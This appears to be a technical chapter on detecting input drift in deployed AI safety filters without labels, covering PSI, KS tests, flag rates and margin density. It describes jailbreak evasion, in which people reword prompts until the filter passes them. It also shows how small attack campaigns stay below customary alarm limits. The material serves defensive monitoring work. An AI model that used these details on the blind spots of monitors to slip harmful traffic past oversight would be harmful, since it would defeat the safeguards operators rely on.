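# Detecting input drift in deployed classifiers without ground-truth labels

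## What drift is and what can be observed without labels

Input drift is a change over time in the data that a deployed classifier receives, compared with the data its developers used to train and tune it. A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have already sorted to assign each input to a class, here "harmful" or "harmless". Its measured error rates hold for inputs that resemble those examples, but they can change when the users, their languages, or the tricks people use to get past the classifier change. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a safety classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone supplies the correct answers. These answers, called ground-truth labels, tend to arrive late or not at all in operation.

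The loss can be large. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks (prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training) and then ran it unchanged on the rest of a ten-month dataset from 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They could measure this rise only because they had labelled the prompts, many of them by hand, but the operator in their threat model does not know the true label of any prompt.

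### The classifier as a barrier

In safety engineering, a barrier is a safeguard between a hazard and the harm it could cause. Engineers often draw barriers in a bow-tie diagram, a technique from other industries that *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) applies to AI developers. The diagram has an unwanted event at the center, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers on the lines between them. A prompt filter belongs on the left side, between a harmful request and the language model that might answer it.

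The filter gives every input a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for inputs more likely to be harmful. The operator fixes a decision threshold, and the filter flags every input whose score reaches it. Systems differ in how they respond to a flag. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for Google's language model in which a score above the threshold can trigger a misuse mitigation in place of the normal answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which a low-compute first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two scores together determined whether the system refused.

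A lower threshold catches more harmful inputs but also blocks more harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates on a validation set, with more weight on wrongly flagged harmless inputs. This threshold depends on the validation data and on the operator's view of how serious each kind of error is, and either can go out of date.

### A filter with one million inputs a day

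Suppose a prompt filter receives one million inputs a day, 1% of them harmful. It flags 95% of the harmful inputs (its catch rate) and 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). One day's traffic then divides as follows.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
| All inputs | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

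The filter misses 500 harmful inputs a day. Its flag rate, the share of all inputs that it flags, follows from the harmful share π, the catch rate c and the false-positive rate f:

flag rate = πc + (1 − π)f = 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01445, or 1.445%.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful:

precision = πc / flag rate = 0.0095 / 0.01445 ≈ 66%.

The filter flags only one harmless input in 200, but harmless inputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so about one flagged input in three is harmless.

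Without labels, the operator can see only the flag rate, in the bottom row of the table. The flag rate depends on three unknowns, π, c and f, and many combinations of them produce 1.445%. The operator also can't use the flag rate as an estimate of the share of traffic that is harmful. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this shortcut "classify and count" and note that it tends to inherit the classifier's bias. Here it would put the harmful share at 1.445% when the true share is 1%, an overestimate of nearly half.

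Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also a poor guide when harmful inputs are rare. The filter's accuracy is 99.455%. If its catch rate fell from 95% to 50%, its accuracy would still be 99.005%, and a filter that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. Loss of accuracy in such a filter therefore has to be defined as a catch rate or false-positive rate that worsens beyond a stated tolerance.

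Working systems can flag a far smaller share of inputs than this one does. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic in December 2025, while an earlier version of the approach had refused 0.38%. On a million inputs a day, 0.05% would be 500 flags a day.

### Why the labels are missing

Deciding whether a prompt is harmful takes time and a written policy. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) define the correct label as the one given by an "oracle", which may be a human annotator or a language model that applies the operator's policy. An oracle can label a stored sample offline, but they consider it impractical to use one on every item of live traffic. Oracles are also imperfect, and their model-based judge agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on another (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1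 is perfect).

True labels can also be delayed, and researchers on data streams call the wait verification latency. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) describes its variants, from null latency, where the label arrives at once, to extreme latency, where it never does. A bank learns of a fraudulent payment when the customer disputes it some weeks later. A prompt filter often gets no such report, because a user whose harmful prompt got through has no reason to report it.

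Prati and Ribeiro de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, write both problems as one condition. A label for input k is available at time t if

k + Δₖ ≤ t and Aₖ = 1,

where Δₖ is the delay and Aₖ records whether anyone ever supplies a label for that input. If neither depends on the classifier or on the true label, an estimate from the labelled inputs is merely out of date. If Aₖ depends on the classifier's own decision, the estimate can be biased. That second case is the common one for a filter, because reviewers naturally look at what the filter stopped. Suppose they check all 14,450 flagged inputs. They learn the precision exactly and learn nothing about the 500 misses, which lie among 985,550 passed inputs at a rate of about one in 1,970.

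A random sample of all traffic avoids this bias but requires a lot of labeling. A team that labels 1,000 random inputs a day will find about ten harmful ones daily, including one that the filter missed roughly every two days. After a month it will have some 300 harmful inputs, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. That estimate is useful but slow to obtain, and few teams would choose to read 30,000 prompts a month for it.

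### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an input and y its correct label. The joint distribution p(x,y) describes how often each pair occurs, and it factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

Here p(x) is the mix of inputs, p(y) the share of each class, p(y|x) the rule that gives the correct label for an input, and p(x|y) the mix of inputs within each class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

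| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y\|x) | virtual drift |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x\|y) | prior probability shift, target shift, global drift |
| Concept shift | p(y\|x) | p(x) | concept drift, real drift |

The terminology is inconsistent. González and colleagues list half a dozen names for label shift alone and observe that many writers use "shift" and "drift" interchangeably. The terms "real" and "virtual" come from work on data streams, such as *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021).

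As an example of covariate shift, suppose that 10% of the filter's traffic is in Portuguese and the rest in English, with 1% of prompts harmful in each language. The filter catches 97% of harmful English prompts and 77% of harmful Portuguese ones, which gives the overall catch rate of 95%. The service then opens in Brazil, and the Portuguese share rises to 40%. The correct label for each prompt stays the same, but the catch rate falls to 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 77% = 89%, and daily misses rise from 500 to 1,100. If we tolerate a drop of, say, two points, this shift is harmful. It would be benign if the filter were equally good in both languages, because the catch rate would not change. Kramár and colleagues found a real case of harmful shift, in which detectors trained on short prompts did not generalize well to very long ones.

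Label shift would occur if a news story doubled the share of harmful prompts to 2% without changing the kinds of harmful prompts. The catch rate and the false-positive rate would stay the same, because each is measured within a single class. Precision would change because it depends on the class mix, as Prati and Ribeiro de Faria stress. Misses would double to 1,000 a day because there would be twice as many harmful prompts.

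Concept shift would occur if the operator revised its policy so that requests for help finding a private person's home address, which it used to allow, now counted as harmful. The same prompts would arrive and receive the same scores, but the correct verdict for some of them would be reversed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this kind of shift can occur where classes are defined only relative to some frame of reference, as harmfulness is. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) suggests that it may also be the hardest of the three to adapt to, since p(y|x) is what a classifier tries to estimate.

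Several factors usually change at once in real traffic, and unlabelled data are not enough to identify which ones. A higher share of harmful prompts also changes the input distribution p(x), so label shift and covariate shift can have the same effect on the unlabelled data. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, states that under his assumptions nobody can tell the two apart from the data alone. For the same reason, estimating the classifier's accuracy from unlabelled inputs requires an assumption about what stayed fixed.

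### Evasion

Evasion differs from other changes in p(x) because a person chooses the new inputs in response to the classifier. Someone who wants a harmful answer rewrites the request until the filter scores it as safe. The rewritten prompt is as harmful as the original, so by the definitions above this is still only a change in p(x). Users in Brazil don't write in Portuguese because the filter is weak in that language, whereas an evader searches for the filter's weaknesses and stops on finding a wording that the filter scores as ordinary. Evasion is hard to detect for the same reason.

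Much of the drift literature sets this case aside. In *Failing Loudly*, a standard comparison of shift detectors, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) say they do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks. Piet and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know of the detector or does not adapt to it. Leong studies both problems but tests targeted evasion separately from drift, with different methods.

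### What remains to observe, and what to ask of it

Three kinds of data can be available for every input without labels. The first is the raw input, with simple features such as its length or language. The second is an embedding, which many classifiers produce. It is the vector of numbers a neural network uses to represent the input internally. The third is the score and the verdict that follows from it. Operators who run the classifier on their own machines can record all of these, while customers of someone else's service may receive a score at most. Each step from text to embedding to score to verdict discards information. Rabanser and colleagues note that many inputs share the same reduced representation, so inputs can in principle change while the distribution of their representations stays the same. They thought this unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately.

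A drift monitor compares two samples of one of these quantities. The reference window is a sample of traffic that the operator accepts as normal, and the current window is a recent sample. The monitor reduces their difference to one number, the drift indicator, and raises an alarm when it exceeds an alarm limit. Leong, for example, freezes the reference scores before monitoring begins and compares them with a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores.

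Operators want a drift monitor to show whether the traffic changed, whether accuracy fell, and whether the decision threshold is still right. A drift indicator detects only a change in traffic, which does not establish either of the others. Leong's monitor raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of trials, but the new traffic in those trials was mostly harmful prompts, compared with a harmless reference. He says the figure measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not lost accuracy. In ordinary operation, distributions change constantly, and Rabanser and colleagues observe that the changes are often benign.

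The absence of alarms is no better as evidence on the second question. Sandoval and Topcu injected five series of simulated attack campaigns into recorded traffic, and each alarm triggered an audit that produced fresh labels. Two of the series ended in a campaign that set off no alarm, so there was no audit and there were no labels to confirm that the campaign had been harmless. They point out that the count of blocked inputs doesn't help either, because harmful inputs that the classifier passes leave that count unchanged.

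The second and third questions can have different answers. If a change in formatting lowered every score by 0.1, the filter would still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones as well as before, and a lower threshold would restore the old catch rate without retraining. If harmful prompts became ten times as common, the operator might want a lower threshold even though neither error rate had changed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) isolates the threshold problem in an experiment on detectors of prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a language model's input). It sets each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on harmless prompts, then applies that threshold unchanged to other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar case in deployment. They set one classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and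 it refused 0.038% of production traffic. We cannot tell from those two figures alone whether the production traffic contained less harm or the classifier missed more of it.

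## The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is a drift indicator for a single variable, such as the length of a prompt. To compute it, the monitor sorts the inputs of the reference window and the current window into the same B bins and compares the share of inputs in each bin. If pⱼ is bin j's share of the reference window and qⱼ its share of the current window, then

PSI = Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ) ln(qⱼ/pⱼ).

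The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a bin adds nothing if its share stays the same and a positive amount if its share moves in either direction.

The index is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/pⱼ), which measures how poorly p describes data that really follow q. That divergence changes when p and q trade places. PSI adds the two directions,

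PSI = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q),

and so has the same value whichever window comes first. Another name for this sum is the Jeffreys divergence, which *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists as a synonym.

The name PSI comes from banking. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1994 introduction to credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. Banks, like operators of prompt filters, get their labels late. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bank can compare predicted with actual defaults only after the outcome period, which is 12 months in the paper's example. In the meantime, the bank checks whether its customers still resemble the ones it built the model on.

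### Computing the index

The operator first chooses a variable to monitor. For a prompt filter, this could be the prompt's length, its language, one coordinate of its embedding, or the filter's score. Language already comes in categories, but the operator has to divide the range of a numeric variable into bins.

A common method is to divide the reference window into ten bins with equal numbers of observations and use the same bin edges for the current window. *Harbormaster* (2026), an anomaly-detection system for shipping, does this and leaves the outermost bins open-ended so that values beyond the reference range still fall into a bin. The two windows must share edges because computing deciles separately for each would put 10% of its observations in every bin, making the index zero regardless of drift.

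Suppose the operator of the filter from the previous section compares prompt lengths in two windows of 10,000 inputs.

| Bin | Words | Reference p | Current q | q − p | ln(q/p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–6 | 10% | 7% | −0.03 | −0.357 | 0.01070 |
| 2 | 7–11 | 10% | 8% | −0.02 | −0.223 | 0.00446 |
| 3 | 12–17 | 10% | 9% | −0.01 | −0.105 | 0.00105 |
| 4 | 18–25 | 10% | 9% | −0.01 | −0.105 | 0.00105 |
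| 5 | 26–36 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 37–52 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 53–80 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 81–140 | 10% | 11% | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.00095 |
| 9 | 141–320 | 10% | 12% | 0.02 | 0.182 | 0.00365 |
| 10 | over 320 | 10% | 14% | 0.04 | 0.336 | 0.01346 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 0 | | **0.0353** |

The index is 0.035. The last column shows that most of the change is in the shortest and longest prompts, which together contribute about two thirds of the index. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) suggests, for a closely related statistic, singling out any bin that contributes more than twice an even share. With ten bins, that threshold is 20%, and only bins 1 and 10 exceed it. An operator who knows that the filter is weak on long prompts would want to look at bin 10.

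The choice of bins can change the index greatly. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) take ten bins that each hold 10%, then move their shares to 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and so on. The index is 0.275. If they merge each neighbouring pair, every merged bin holds 20% as before and the index falls to zero. The order of the bins has no effect, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. If one bin falls from 10% to 5% and another rises from 10% to 15%, the index is 0.055 whether the two are neighbours or at opposite ends of the scale.

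Empty bins cause a different problem. If a bin is empty in only one of the windows, the logarithm is infinite, and so is the index. This happened when du Pisanie, Budde and their co-authors drew two samples from the same distribution of debts. The bin for very large debts held nobody in the first sample and a handful of people in the second. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* describes a more extreme case. Software chose equal-width bins for samples from bell curves, and only 4 of 1,800 simulated comparisons gave a finite index.

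Operators can merge sparse bins or set a floor for every bin's share. *Harbormaster* uses a floor of one in a million, which is harmless when each bin holds about a tenth of the reference window, because such bins are almost never empty by chance. The same floor would be a bad choice for a bin that holds 1% of the reference window. In a current window of 200 inputs, such a bin is empty by chance 13% of the time, and each time it adds 0.092 to the index. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small bin can dominate the total even when no bin is empty. For data with small categories, Ba prefers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite when a bin is empty and can't exceed ln 2, but the 2025 paper notes that it is also less sensitive to shifts.

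### The limits of 0.10 and 0.25

Lewis held that a value below 0.10 required no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 should be investigated, and a value above 0.25 was a material change that might require a new model. Alibaba Cloud still gives these limits to users of its machine-learning tools on its *population stability index* page, while *Metric Hub* sets the upper limit at 0.2. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that practitioners used the limits without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

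The false-alarm rate depends on the size of the windows. For small changes ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p, so

PSI ≈ Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)²/pⱼ.

Even if nothing has changed, two random samples of n and m inputs will differ a little. In a bin with true share s, the difference between the two observed shares has variance s(1 − s)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by s and adding up the bins gives an expected index of (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). Ba sets out the full result, which is that under no change the index approximately follows

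(1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1),

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The approximation needs at least five expected inputs in every bin. For ten bins and two windows of equal size it gives these values, where the 5% limit is the value that the index exceeds 5% of the time with no drift.

| Inputs in each window | Expected index, no drift | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | 5% limit |
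|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.169 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.3% | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | practically zero | 0.0034 |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | practically zero | 0.00034 |

A limit of 0.10 gives a 5% false-alarm rate only when each window has about 340 inputs, which the example filter receives in half a minute. With 200 inputs per window, the false-alarm rate is about one in three. With 100,000, 0.10 is about 300 times the limit that would give a 5% rate.

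Simulations agree with the formula. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a million stable samples at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 inputs, and the index never reached 0.10. Potgieter and colleagues drew samples of only 50 inputs in ten bins, with no shift, and the index reached 0.25 in 24% of them. The chi-squared approximation predicts 19%.

Both teams treated the reference shares as known exactly, which removes the 1/n term. An operator whose reference window is a sample should keep that term. Ba calculates that, with equal windows, leaving it out raises a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to about 31.5% with five bins and 49% with ten.

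Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a shift with a true index of 0.1. The index reached 0.25 more than half the time in samples of 50, but only 0.03% of the time in samples of 500. They count the lower rate as a failure to detect a moderate shift. The problem seems to lie more with the small samples, since a large sample that gives a value near 0.1 has measured the shift correctly. On real data, the index can cross both limits within a year. *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit-risk assessment, reports that the index for borrowers' use of their revolving credit rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018, though it does not treat this alone as proof that the model had got worse.

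### How a small share of new traffic is diluted

For a safety filter, the more serious problem with a limit of 0.10 is that it takes a very large change to reach it. Suppose a share ε of the current window comes from a new source, such as a group of users with a new jailbreak, and the rest looks like the reference window. If the new source puts a share rⱼ of its inputs in bin j, then

qⱼ = (1 − ε)pⱼ + εrⱼ, so qⱼ − pⱼ = ε(rⱼ − pⱼ),

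and for small ε

PSI ≈ ε² Σⱼ (rⱼ − pⱼ)²/pⱼ.

The index grows with the square of the contaminated share, so halving that share cuts the index to a quarter. If the new inputs have the same length distribution as the old ones, every rⱼ equals pⱼ and the index stays at zero no matter how many new inputs there are.

With ten equal bins, the contamination shows most clearly when all of it falls into one bin. The sum is then 9 and the index is about 9ε². The exact expression is

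PSI = 0.9 ε ln[(1 + 9ε)/(1 − ε)].

| Contaminated share ε | PSI |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0009 |
| 5% | 0.019 |
| 12.5% | 0.10 |
| 21% | 0.25 |

The index reaches 0.10 when one input in eight comes from the new source, and 0.25 when about one in five does. In the example filter, only 1% of inputs are harmful. If that share rose to 10% and every additional harmful prompt fell into the same length bin, the index would be 0.057, and the operator would take no action under Lewis's limits.

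Finer bins help somewhat. With twenty equal bins, the index reaches 0.10 at only 9.4% contamination, although the expected noise roughly doubles. A narrow bin in the right place helps much more. If the new prompts are all extremely long and land in a bin that held 0.1% of the reference window, 1% contamination gives an index of 0.024. This is about 28 times the value with ten equal bins, which group these rare inputs with more ordinary ones. An operator who anticipates a particular kind of attack can therefore give it its own bin, provided the windows are large enough for that bin to receive enough inputs, but this doesn't help with attacks that nobody has anticipated.

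### Proposed repairs

The simplest repair is to replace 0.10 with the 5% limit for the windows in use. This controls false alarms in small samples, but in large ones it produces alarms for changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and Visagie moved one of ten bins from 10% to 9.5% and another to 10.5%. With 100,000 inputs, a test at the 5% level detected this change more than 99.9% of the time. *Harbormaster* reports drift if the index is at least 0.25, or if it is at least 0.1 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the two cumulative distributions, is significant at 5%. Requiring the test removes most false alarms in small windows, but it doesn't help with dilution, because an index below 0.1 never triggers an alarm.

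Potgieter and colleagues propose the Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS), the sum Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)²/pⱼ from the approximation above. They count two populations as resembling each other if no bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, rather than assuming that nothing has changed. They calculate two limits from the worst case that δ permits, which divide the results into green (keep the model), amber (watch it more closely) and red (rebuild it).

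The PRS result depends heavily on how the operator sets the tolerance, δ. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues recommend ties δ to the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With ten equal bins, δ is 0.94 percentage points for a sample of 500 and 0.47 for 2,000, and the red limit falls from 0.049 to 0.012. Both limits are about 24.4 divided by the sample size, whereas an ordinary 5% limit with a known reference is 16.9 divided by the sample size. With this formula, the PRS is therefore a more lenient significance test, and small changes still give a red result in very large samples. In one of their bank examples, 10,000 customers fell into 20 groups that were expected to hold 500 each but held between 440 and 572. The PSI was 0.0045 and the PRS result was red. The example includes no data on defaults, so it does not show whether the model needed rebuilding.

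Potgieter and colleagues present their formula as one possible choice. If an operator instead fixed δ at two percentage points, the limit for ten equal bins would level off near 0.04 as the windows grew, because 0.04 is the largest PRS possible within that tolerance.

The Unstable Population Indicator modifies PSI so that an empty bin no longer makes the result infinite. It adds a small amount to both shares inside the logarithm, equivalent to one extra input spread evenly over all the bins. When the samples are large and the bins are well filled, its value is almost identical to PSI. Its developers advise against using the same cut-off everywhere and recommend choosing one for each use by experiment.

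There is also a good case for a fixed limit that ignores sample size. Somebody has to spend time on each alarm, so an alarm should mean that the change is large enough to act on, and the size of a change does not depend on how many inputs the operator collected. PSI can measure that size. For two normal distributions with the same spread, PSI before binning equals the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so 0.10 corresponds to a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations and 0.25 to a shift of 0.5. Other measures are easier to explain. Du Pisanie and Visagie use the largest relative change in any bin, with 20% as an example tolerance. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest both an average of standardized changes across bins, with a limit of 0.1, and the overlap between the two distributions. In the prompt-length example the overlap is 93%, so 7% of the traffic would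 have to change bins to restore the old distribution.

The rules disagree about that example, even though the data are the same.

| Rule, with 10,000 inputs per window | Value | Limit | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, customary lower limit | 0.035 | 0.10 | No |
| PSI, 5% limit | 0.035 | 0.0034 | Yes |
| PRS, recommended settings, red | 0.036 | 0.0024 | Yes |
| Largest relative change in a bin | 40% | 20%, plus an allowance for sampling error | Yes |
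| Average standardized change | 0.047 | 0.1 | No |

A fixed limit makes sense for a safety filter if the operator derives it from the smallest contamination that matters. If that is 1% of traffic, concentrated in one of ten equal bins, the dilution formula gives an index of 0.0009, less than a hundredth of the customary limit. Distinguishing such a small change from noise requires large windows. With about 35,000 inputs in each, a test at the 5% level detects the change 80% of the time. The example filter receives that many inputs in under an hour. Ordinary variation between morning and evening could easily exceed such a low limit, so the operator must choose the reference window carefully, and must also allow for repeated testing.

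### Changes in how features combine

Operators usually compute one index for each feature. With 20 independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Ba applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected proportion of alarms that are false. No such correction helps when only the relationships between features change.

*When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) gives a minimal example with two normally distributed variables whose correlation is ρ in one population and −ρ in the other. Each variable has the same distribution in both populations, so an index computed on either variable alone is zero, but the slope from regressing one variable on the other changes sign.

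The same thing can happen to the prompt filter. Suppose that 10% of prompts are in Portuguese and 10% are long, in both windows.

| | Reference | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Long, Portuguese | 1% | 7% |
| Long, English | 9% | 3% |
| Short, Portuguese | 9% | 3% |
| Short, English | 81% | 87% |

The index is zero for both language and length, but long Portuguese prompts have become seven times as common. If the filter is weak on them, its catch rate will fall. An index computed over the four combinations of language and length is 0.25, which reaches Lewis's upper limit.

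Four combinations are easy to monitor, but ten features with ten bins each have ten billion combinations, nearly all of them empty. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* suggests summing the squares of the single-feature values instead. In the Portuguese example, both values are zero, so the sum is too. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses PSI alongside the distance between the two datasets' correlation matrices. That distance would detect the reversed correlation, but it covers only numeric features and can miss nonlinear relationships. Two-sample tests on embeddings avoid bins by comparing whole vectors.

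## Monitoring confidence scores and flag rates

A classifier's score depends on the combination of an input's features, so it can reveal changes that an index on each feature misses, such as the rise in long Portuguese prompts. If the filter tends to score these prompts higher or lower than others, the distribution of its scores will shift. Monitoring scores also takes little extra computation, because the filter already scores every input.

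### Flag rates and class counts

The flag rate is the simplest of these indicators, and it responds strongly to the class mix. If the harmful share of the example filter's traffic doubles from 1% to 2% and the error rates stay the same, the flag rate rises from 1.445% to 2.39%. A test at the 5% level detects this rise 80% of the time with about 3,300 inputs, or five minutes of traffic, in each window.

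A fall in the catch rate is much harder to detect. It affects only harmful inputs, so the flag rate falls by π times the drop in the catch rate. In the Brazilian example, where the catch rate fell from 95% to 89%, the flag rate falls from 1.445% to 1.385% if the false-positive rate is the same in both languages. Detecting that with the same reliability takes about 600,000 inputs per window, more than half a day's traffic. A rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.56% would offset it.

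Some filters also name a category of harm, and the operator can then compare the counts of all predicted classes. Rabanser and colleagues use Pearson's chi-squared test for this:

X² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Oᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²/Eᵢⱼ.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of inputs in window i that the classifier assigned to class j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if both windows had the same class shares. With C classes and no change, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. With two classes, the test is equivalent to comparing flag rates, but with three or more it can detect a change that leaves the flag rate unchanged, as in this invented example.

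| Predicted class | Reference | Current | Contribution to X² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 98,555 | 98,555 | 0 |
| Violence | 500 | 350 | 26.5 |
| Self-harm | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Fraud | 345 | 345 | 0 |
| Weapons | 300 | 450 | 30.0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | **56.5** |

The 5% limit for five classes is 9.5, so the test raises an alarm. The operator still has to find out whether users are asking more about weapons or the filter is categorizing the same requests differently.

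### Mean confidence and margin density

Confidence is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts. With a decision threshold of 0.5, a harmfulness score of 0.03 means the classifier predicts harmless with 97% confidence. Mean confidence is the average over a window. If the scores are calibrated on current traffic, mean confidence equals the classifier's accuracy, and several methods of estimating accuracy without labels rely on this. It is a rather insensitive indicator of drift, because increases on some inputs offset decreases on others and because easy harmless inputs dominate the average. If confidence drops from 99% to 60% on one input in a hundred, the mean falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

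Margin density looks only at the doubtful cases. It is the share of inputs whose score s lies within a chosen distance δ of the decision threshold t:

margin density = (number of inputs with |s − t| ≤ δ) / (number of inputs).

With a threshold of t = 0.5 and a margin of δ = 0.1, margin density counts the inputs that score between 0.4 and 0.6. Small changes in wording can change the classifier's decision on these inputs, so a rising margin density suggests that more of the traffic falls where the classifier separates the classes poorly.

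The normal level of such an indicator can be hard to estimate. Sandoval and Topcu monitored a similar one, the share of verdicts below a fixed confidence level, on traffic without injected attacks. The share was 6.1% in the sample they used to set the alarm limit and 7.3% in the traffic that followed. This small difference caused a false alarm in all 90 drift-free runs, which they had built from a single stream. When they allowed a false-alarm rate of only 5% and set the limit by replaying the reference data, the number of runs with a false alarm fell to 8.

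Some classifiers produce almost no scores near the decision threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient* (2026) reports on a guard model (a language model trained to screen prompts or answers) that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, its margin density would stay near zero even if its accuracy fell. In the same paper, a guard trained to give only the label had smoother scores, and its confidence and accuracy differed by 4.3 percentage points on average.

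### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of scores, with no bins or margin to choose. For any value z, let F_ref(z) be the share of reference scores at or below z, and F_cur(z) the same share in the current window. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|.

If nothing has changed and the windows hold n and m scores, the chance that D exceeds x·√((n + m)/(nm)) is about 2·exp(−2x²) in large samples. Setting this chance to 5% gives x ≈ 1.36, so the 5% limit is

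D > 1.36·√((n + m)/(nm)).

With 1,000 scores in each window, the limit is a gap of about 6 percentage points. That is a lot to ask of a filter for rare harms. Suppose the harmful share changes from π to π′ while the scores within each class keep their distributions, F_harmful and F_harmless. Then

F_cur(z) − F_ref(z) = (π′ − π)·(F_harmful(z) − F_harmless(z)).

The second factor lies between −1 and 1, so doubling the harmful share from 1% to 2% produces a gap of at most one percentage point, even if the classifier separates the classes perfectly. A one-point gap equals the limit only when each window has about 37,000 scores, which the example filter takes 53 minutes to collect.

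The flag rate shows the same change with far fewer inputs. The next table compares the KS limit with the smallest change in flag rate that is significant at 5%, given a baseline flag rate of 1.445%.

| Scores in each window | KS limit, percentage points | Flag-rate limit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| 37,000 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

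Doubling the harmful share moves the flag rate by 0.945 percentage points. With 10,000 scores per window, that is almost three times the flag-rate limit but only half the KS limit. The KS limit allows for chance gaps at every score, and these are largest near the median. Only about 1.4% of inputs score above the decision threshold, so that share varies much less by chance.

The KS test is better than the flag rate at detecting small shifts in many scores. If a formatting change raised typical harmless scores from 0.02 to 0.04, hardly any inputs would cross the decision threshold and the flag rate would barely change, but D, the largest gap between the two cumulative score distributions, could be very large. If a classifier's scores are nearly all zero or one, D is close to the change in the flag rate, and the operator may as well test the flag rate directly.

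Published results for the KS test come from changes much larger than a doubling of a 1% share. Leong used windows of only 100 scores, for which the formula gives a limit of 19 points, and his alarms came on average about 40 inputs after the change. By then the new traffic, mostly harmful prompts, made up some 40% of the window. Sandoval and Topcu simulated campaigns in which the share of traffic from a new category of harm rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items, and they monitored the scores of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. The KS test detected all 100 campaigns and gave no false alarm in the 90 drift-free runs. At the first alarm, however, the median campaign already supplied 13.4% of the traffic, which would be 134,000 inputs a day for the example filter. Because the share kept rising in every campaign, the experiment doesn't show whether one that levelled off at 5%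 would have raised an alarm.

### Black-box shift detection

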